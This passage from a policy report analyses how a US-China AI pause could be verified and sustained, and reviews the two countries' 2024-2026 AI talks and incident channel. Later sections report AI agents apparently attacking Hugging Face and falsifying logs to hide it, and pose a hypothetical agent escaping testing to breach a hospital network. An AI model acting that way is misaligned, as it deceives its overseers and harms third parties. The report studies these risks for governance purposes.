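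Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that it is technically possible to control declared chips and track new ones. They don't examine how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement, or whether the two countries would accept inspections that could also help an attacker.

### Finding the chips a state hides

Hidden data centres are the weakest point in checking an agreement. Epoch AI's public research has located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though that search covered only very large facilities. It has traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, but that roughly a million might stay unaccounted for.

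Large data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test, a computer program recognised every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 H100-equivalents, but missed all four of the smaller ones. Small data centres are also hard to pick out in electricity records, because they use no more power than many ordinary businesses.

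How much this matters depends on the limit that inspectors have to enforce. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare ban training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Extending their calculation to larger sites gives the following times:

| Hidden site (H100-equivalents) | How visible it is | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
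|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container, with no distinctive cooling | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Usually visible to satellites, unless the owner disguises it | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 3 hours | 4 months |

To enforce the MIRI limit, inspectors would have to find sites the size of a shipping container. To enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, they could concentrate on very large data centres, but developers could legally build much more capable AI. The higher limit would also become less effective as algorithms improved. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. An agreement that was easy to check at first could then require inspectors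 to search for container-sized sites.

According to the summary above, Plan A aims to track 98.5% of chips. At today's stock, the untracked 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips. A state could train a powerful model with that many, but it would have to either put them in one place, where others might see them, or spread them out and train the model more slowly. The plan assumes that untrackable computing power will become feasible in about ten years.

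The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents is uncertain and rests on a single analysis by an outside researcher. Intelligence agencies can probably find smaller sites by combining satellite images with intercepted messages and informants. But a site would be harder to find if its owner tried hard to hide it, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

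### What chip counts miss

A state could keep improving its algorithms without a large data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), by the MIRI draft's lead author, Aaron Scher, examines how to detect such work. It cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these advances with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Eight is half the number that the MIRI draft would let anyone run without monitoring.

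Many ideas that work on a few chips fail in a large model, so a secret laboratory would eventually need more computing power to test them. Inspectors could therefore review the code for every training run in a monitored data centre and look for unfamiliar methods. A cheat could still invent a better algorithm, but could not use it on the world's biggest clusters without risking discovery.

The other approach is to watch people. Scher thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance frontier AI. He lists 28 mechanisms for enforcing research limits, and the ones governments could use soonest include interviews, ordinary intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers. A US financial regulator already pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers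 and their families. That would probably matter most for people in China, where the authorities could treat reporting to foreign inspectors as spying.

Automated code reviews could flag forbidden work without showing the code to foreign inspectors. The reviews would have to be hard to fool, and inspectors would need proof that a company had submitted all its code. Scher warns that officials could abuse research controls to suppress legitimate science or political opponents.

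Watching people will also become less useful as AI takes over research. A secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model, with few or no people who might reveal it. Plan A would pause AI at roughly that stage, so its inspectors would have to rely on finding almost every significant cluster of chips. The MIRI draft would halt AI development before that stage, unless it came into force too late.

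### Why a pause might have a clock

Inspectors also have to find a breach while the other side can still respond. Gan models how that response window changes during a pause. A leading country and a rival both stop improving their AI, but the rival may secretly resume. Its monthly progress is then:

rival's progress = starting research speed × growth in research capacity × help from its own AI + 10.6% × its distance behind the leader

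The terms before the plus sign describe the rival's own research. In the model, research capacity doubles every year, and AI speeds up research as it improves. The last term is diffusion, meaning what the rival learns from the leader through publications, products or theft. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the rival gets closer.

In Gan's main example, the rival starts six months behind and draws 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. If the leader halts, the rival needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because it has less left to copy as the gap narrows. Once it has closed half the gap, its progress from diffusion has halved, and it must rely more on its own slower research.

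This head start shrinks during a pause even if both sides comply. Both countries keep installing chips while their AI stays the same, so a programme that restarts later would run faster. After 12 months of compliance, the rival would need only 8.61 months to catch up, and after 24 months only 5.74. Comparing the two countries' best models would not reveal this change.

Gan then asks whether both governments would still choose to cooperate. In the example, each country gets 2.5 from a successful pause, 1 from a race and 3.2 from cheating without being caught in time. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to remove the gain from cheating, since a 32% chance of 1 and a 68% chance of 3.2 average about 2.5. At that rate, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. A government that feared for its survival would probably demand much better odds.

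As the response window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster, which costs more. At month 18.9, adequate monitoring would cost each country the whole benefit of pausing instead of racing. Other assumptions move this date considerably:

| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| The agreement also commits the rival to match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
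| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The rival has the leader's computing power but is still six months behind | Cooperation never starts |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, and so more valuable to both sides. With cheaper monitoring, the model stops applying after month 31.8, but deterrence doesn't fail then. The planned pause lasts 36 months, so the leader would restart before a rival that began cheating after month 31.8 could catch up.

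These dates are not forecasts, because the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's own example, and the 81% comes from fitting the model to them. Gan says the values he gives to survival and control are not based on evidence. The model also leaves out the security risks of transparency. Even when the conditions for cooperation hold, racing by both sides remains a stable outcome (an equilibrium), as in the stag hunt.

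The main example may also overstate the leader's advantage. In it, the rival's own research is only as strong as about 1.7% of the leader's computing power would make it. Since 2022, China has received about a seventh as much new AI compute as the United States. If Chinese developers used theirs equally well and remained six months behind, Gan's results for more evenly matched rivals suggest that cooperation would end between month 2.5 and month 8. The real imbalance in research may be smaller or larger than this comparison implies.

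Being overtaken may also matter less than it does in the model. In the main example, a rival that cheated from the start would pass the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be the first to reach AI that is better than human experts in every field. Cheating would therefore help the rival only if a temporary lead was useful in itself, for instance for an attack.

A greater danger doesn't always make the agreement stronger. When Gan uses the much higher risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather let a rival cheat than resume racing, so its threat to race isn't believable. Six months of safety research make a race safe enough for the threat to be believable, but monitoring becomes too expensive after month 10.4. An agreement would need another penalty at the start, such as sanctions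 or the ability to disable the cheat's data centres.

Growth in computing power shortens the response window, so an agreement could slow this by limiting new chips, as the MIRI draft would with its production caps. Plan A's five-year pause would be much harder to sustain if both countries kept expanding their data centres. Production caps would hurt chipmakers and anyone who wanted more access to existing AI. Better algorithms could also shorten the response window, even if the number of chips stayed the same.

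### When slowing down alone backfires

Gan also finds that some domestic safety rules can raise global risk while a rival is racing. When neither country slows down, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world is 80%. Capping the monthly risk that the leader's developers may take raises that chance to 97%, even though, ignoring the rival, it reduces the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%.

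Another rule requires developers to use older models for AI research. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for this purpose is a mild version. In Gan's example, a stronger version reduces the leader's own risk to 68% but raises the global risk to 87%. Both rules slow the leader late in development, when AI is most dangerous. This gives the rival time to build equally dangerous systems, with less safety research behind them.

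Other measures taken alone reduce the global risk. Moving a quarter of the leader's computing power from customers to safety research lowers it to 57%. A 12-month pause that the leader spends on safety research lowers it to 29%. A domestic rule is therefore less likely to backfire if it comes early and produces safety research, instead of only holding developers back near the end.

For the first year, a mutual pause is barely better than the leader pausing alone, with a risk of 27%. But a leader pausing alone has to restart after 12 months to avoid being overtaken, while a mutual pause can continue, and one of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%.

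All these figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the rival goes on to finish its own AI with weaker safety research. The risk is then 79% with the 24-month mutual pause and 94% with the leader's 12-month pause. A country that worries about accidents abroad therefore has good reason to share its safety methods, and a temporary pause is no substitute for getting its rival to use them.

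### States outside the agreement

An agreement between the United States and China would not bind anyone else. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before another developer did.

Several middle powers could help prevent this by refusing to supply countries outside the agreement. The Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines, South Korea could withhold memory chips, and Japan could withhold other equipment. Taiwan is a harder case because China would not accept it as a full member. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan lets international inspectors into its nuclear plants although it has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories.

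Middle powers could also provide inspectors and help pay for monitoring. In Gan's model, each country's monitoring costs strongly affect how long cooperation lasts, so outside funding could extend it. Washington and Beijing would probably still insist on checking each other themselves, but a third country's experts could help when one accused the other of cheating.

These governments may not want to enforce rules they can't change. Under the MIRI draft, only the United States and China would start with seats on the governing council, and each could veto its decisions. Other members could join some discussions if the two allowed it. France or India could see this as domination by two states instead of one. Offering seats to the countries that supply the chips would make the agreement fairer, but every additional veto would make it slower to adapt as AI changed.

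To encourage countries to join, the draft reserves supervised access to chips and chipmaking equipment for members. Outsiders could still rent computing power in members' data centres, where inspectors would monitor its use. These terms would suit a country that mainly wants AI for business, but would do less to persuade a government that wanted an independent military capability or did not trust either superpower.

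A state could also undermine the agreement without leaving it, by doing little to stop chip smuggling. The agreement would at least give China a reason to oppose smuggling, because smuggled chips could supply a secret project aimed at either power.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how widely such a system can spread and where it can fail. It has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea left before testing its own. The world has so far survived these exceptions because owning a bomb doesn't automatically destroy anyone, but Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence could.

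Sanctions or sabotage might stop a small state from building one, but would be much riskier against Russia because of its nuclear weapons. Russia has few advanced chips of its own, so limiting its supply would be safer than attacking a finished project. That would require China to restrict supplies to a partner, and the United States to trust that China was doing so.

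## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

By 4 December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks, to warn each other about serious AI incidents and to keep decisions about nuclear weapons under human control. American officials say the two countries have also agreed to involve people in other major military decisions. None of these agreements limits how either country develops AI or includes a way to check compliance. They are more like a Cold War hotline than the treaties and pauses described above.

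### From Geneva to Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The two sides issued no joint statement.

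The two governments also seem to have wanted different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw them mainly as part of a wider effort to steady relations, much like its earlier talks with Washington on climate change. American officials wanted a specialised channel for managing the risks of advanced AI. If Beijing values AI talks as a sign of good relations, it may be quick to suspend them when relations are bad.

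In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to agree on, since neither government is known to have wanted AI to make that decision. The agreement covers only the final decision, so AI could still help detect an incoming attack or advise a president how to respond, and a person who acts on a false warning can start a nuclear war.

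### Two summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments agreed to resume talks on AI. China's foreign ministry announced the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former American officials supported the idea partly because it would give Washington insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could hope to learn the same about the United States, so both sides have reason to attend but disclose little.

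The first round took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials responsible for trade had therefore taken over a subject that diplomats and security officials had handled in Geneva.

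Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government published its own account of what they had agreed. The American wording below is from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), and the Chinese wording is from Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

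| | White House | Chinese state media |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Warnings | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

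The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but Xinhua's report does not use the term. Because the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, the two texts probably describe the same talks. The term could still mislead people into thinking the governments are negotiating over systems far more capable than humans. It could also cause trouble if officials ever have to define an "SI incident".

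The two governments may also expect different benefits. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026), while American officials have mostly talked about avoiding accidents and misunderstandings.

### Did the November talks take place?

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report by ChinaTechNews. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI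 Dialogue* (2026) reports him saying that the two countries were still establishing the incident channel.

Two days later, an editorial in the state-run China Daily also called for more dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. Brookings lists the link between the dialogue and chip controls among the questions the two governments still have to settle.

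United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese outlet Caixin that it was still due that month, and suggested that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. By 4 December, neither government appeared to have announced that the meeting had happened. Officials may have met quietly or postponed it, but there is no good public evidence that the dialogue has moved beyond its first round.

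### A promise about military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. According to VOA, no written statement released after the meeting included this agreement.

The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as saying that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention any specific limits on military systems. Xi may have privately accepted a military rule that China did not want to publish, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a firmer promise than Xi had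 intended. Either way, if one side later accused the other of breaking the agreement, it would have no text to cite.

Neither government has explained what human involvement means. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or whether someone would have to confirm every strike. Even the stricter rule might not ensure careful review. If an AI system proposed 200 targets in an hour and one officer had to approve each, the officer would have 18 seconds per target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to act faster than their opponents, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. American commanders would also be tempted to do so.

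The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions than the 2024 nuclear statement, including many that armed forces may want to automate. That makes it more useful if both sides keep it, but also more tempting to break. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance. Inspectors would have the same trouble here as with other military uses of AI, because software that waits for human approval can look identical to software that doesn't.

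### What an incident channel needs

The incident channel may be the most useful thing the two governments have agreed on, because a true warning can help both of them even if they don't trust each other. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) finds nothing in their public statements about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

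A government can warn its rival about an AI accident only if it knows about the accident itself. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Reports under New York's RAISE Act will go to the state, not to the federal officials who deal with Beijing. Companies can also be slow to discover what their own systems have done. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July, but the company did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

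The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for using the channel. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold, such as serious physical or economic harm. Triolo's trigger could have led to frequent messages in 2026 if many of the organisations that OpenAI alerted about its agents were in China, while Chan's threshold might have led to none. Frequent minor alerts would at least give officials practice, but they might also teach them to ignore the channel.

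A threshold also has to account for the temptation to stay silent. Suppose that admitting an accident would do a government 2 units of harm, through embarrassment and legal claims, while an exposed cover-up would do 10. The government does better to admit the accident only if its rival has more than a 20% chance of tracing it. A rule based on visible damage, which a rival is more likely to trace, would therefore be easier to sustain than one covering near misses inside a laboratory, even though near misses may reveal more about the danger of losing control.

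Someone with technical knowledge has to be on duty to send and understand the warnings. Triolo suggests that these staff could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The most serious cases would also need to reach national leaders quickly. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that the leaders of both countries should talk soon after any incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

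The fourth requirement is a way to protect sensitive information. A useful warning may reveal how a company tests its models, where a victim's network is weak or how well a government can trace an intrusion. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful during tense periods, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides handled such information.

### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

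Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills when the agent escapes and enters the network of a hospital in Shanghai, where patient records go offline. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to servers in Virginia, and it looks to them like the work of an American cyber unit. If this happens during a crisis over Taiwan, they may take it for the start of a larger attack.

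The channel can help only if the company notices the escape and reports it. American officials then have to decide that a hospital failure meets the threshold and send a message to Beijing. They should say which servers the agent used, when it entered the network and whether the company has shut it down. Chinese staff can compare these details with the hospital's records, block the servers and search for copies of the agent.

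Matching details would show that the warning concerned the right incident, but not that the incident was an accident, because an American cyber unit would know the same details. China might ask for the company's records of the test, but the company would be reluctant to hand them over, and they might be unreliable. According to VOA, Reuters reported that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

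The agent might also have used an unknown flaw in common software. The hospital would need to know about the flaw to keep other intruders out. But thousands of American networks might have the same flaw, and Chinese hackers could exploit it until the software was patched. American officials could send the list of servers immediately and describe the flaw once a patch was ready. The two governments would do better to agree on such rules before an incident.

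Speed matters too. China might retaliate well before the 72-hour reporting deadline in New York's law.

A Chinese agent in an American hospital could be harder to deal with, because it might be running on an open-weight model that a criminal in a third country had downloaded. The Chinese government might then know no more about the incident than the Americans did. Brookings includes open-source models among the issues the dialogue still has to address.

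### Would the channel survive a crisis?

A similar arrangement for ships and aircraft gives some idea of how durable the AI channel might be. In 1998, the American and Chinese armed forces agreed to meet regularly about safety at sea and in the air. The meetings stopped in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. They resumed in April 2024 and have since taken place twice a year.

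The two armed forces went 20 months without these talks, starting when a collision near Taiwan would have been especially dangerous. China has also refused to answer calls at such times. The Pentagon said that the Chinese defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The maritime talks, however, resumed with their rules and procedures intact. An AI channel with written procedures would probably be easier to revive than one that depended on two presidents getting along.

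Unlike the maritime talks, the AI dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, so a quarrel over tariffs, rare earths or chips could interrupt it even if neither side had any complaint about AI. In September, Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by only two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The link to trade might also help the dialogue, since trade officials meet often and both governments want those meetings to continue. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on regular work below the presidential level suggested an effort to make stability more durable.

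Military contacts have increased. Officials from the two defence ministries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and the maritime talks took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. However, a military memorandum that Beijing announced in September was still unfinished in early December. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) relays a report that disagreements within the US administration had slowed it. The memorandum is about preventing military accidents, which the two sides have discussed since 1998, so detailed rules for AI incidents may take longer.

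### What scientists can do

Scientists from both countries have discussed the dangers more openly than their governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, have brought together Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and Chinese researchers such as Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed several red lines. They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about any of this.

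At a later meeting in Venice, the scientists called for international agreements on emergency preparedness, including incident reporting, two years before Washington and Beijing announced their channel. This doesn't show that the scientists influenced the governments, which also had the incidents of 2026 to consider. But officials looking for a threshold could start with the red line on cyberattacks, which people from both countries have endorsed. The scientists cannot bind anyone, and their agreement is weak evidence that two governments with military interests at stake would accept the same red lines.

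Joint research would go further than joint statements, but it could also help a rival. Ben Bucknall and co-authors (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider how a project might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side a chance to harm the other. They conclude that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

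A protocol might describe how long to test a model before release or who should review the results. Sharing it would reveal very little about how to build a better model. Sharing a set of difficult hacking tests is riskier, because a developer could use them to train a model to hack. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects could include either, so beginning with protocols would be safest. Research on verification would also produce tools that a more ambitious agreement would need. But the two sides would still have to be careful, because engineers who study how to secure a monitoring device also learn how to defeat it.

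### China's proposals and the three-power summit

China has also tried to influence AI rules through the United Nations and other international bodies. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China said that all countries should have equal rights to develop AI, and opposed using "technological monopolies" to obstruct them. The United States supported a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the UN General Assembly adopted in July 2024. A year later, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation.

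These proposals would give smaller countries more of a voice than a deal between the United States and China would. They would also serve China's interests, because a rule against obstructing other countries' AI would count against American chip controls. They focus much more on sharing the benefits of AI than on limiting the most dangerous systems.

China has found some support among countries that matter to the chip supply chain. In 2026, the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers backed stronger multilateral governance of military AI and an appropriate role for the UN, according to World Journal's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理*. But a global body would have little control over frontier AI without the United States, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". For now, only the bilateral talks include both leading AI powers.

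Russia is not part of those talks, although the leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times (2026), they issued a "Declaration toward Peace" committing them to maintain strategic stability, and Xi called for mechanisms to prevent crises. The Korea Times lists UN reform, nuclear risk reduction, energy supplies and international courts among the declaration's subjects, but not AI. The commitment on nuclear risks could still matter to Russia if it led to talks about how AI affects nuclear deterrence.

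### How much more is possible?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September agreements may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on given their current relations. In his view, China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still thinks the dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence between them.

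The events of November do little to contradict him. Only Bessent has described the Shenzhen understanding as going beyond the September texts. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said on 1 December that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China", but he insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. That position would allow measures to prevent accidents, but not measures that required the United States to give up an advantage.

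Other specialists set a lower standard for success. Sam Bresnick of CSET calls a conversation about risks "the low-hanging fruit", and Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. This is plausible, because officials who have handled a few minor incidents together would know whom to call about a serious one. But the maritime talks have continued, with interruptions, for almost three decades without leading either country to limit its navy. A working incident channel could likewise prevent a war over a runaway agent without slowing either country's development of more powerful AI.
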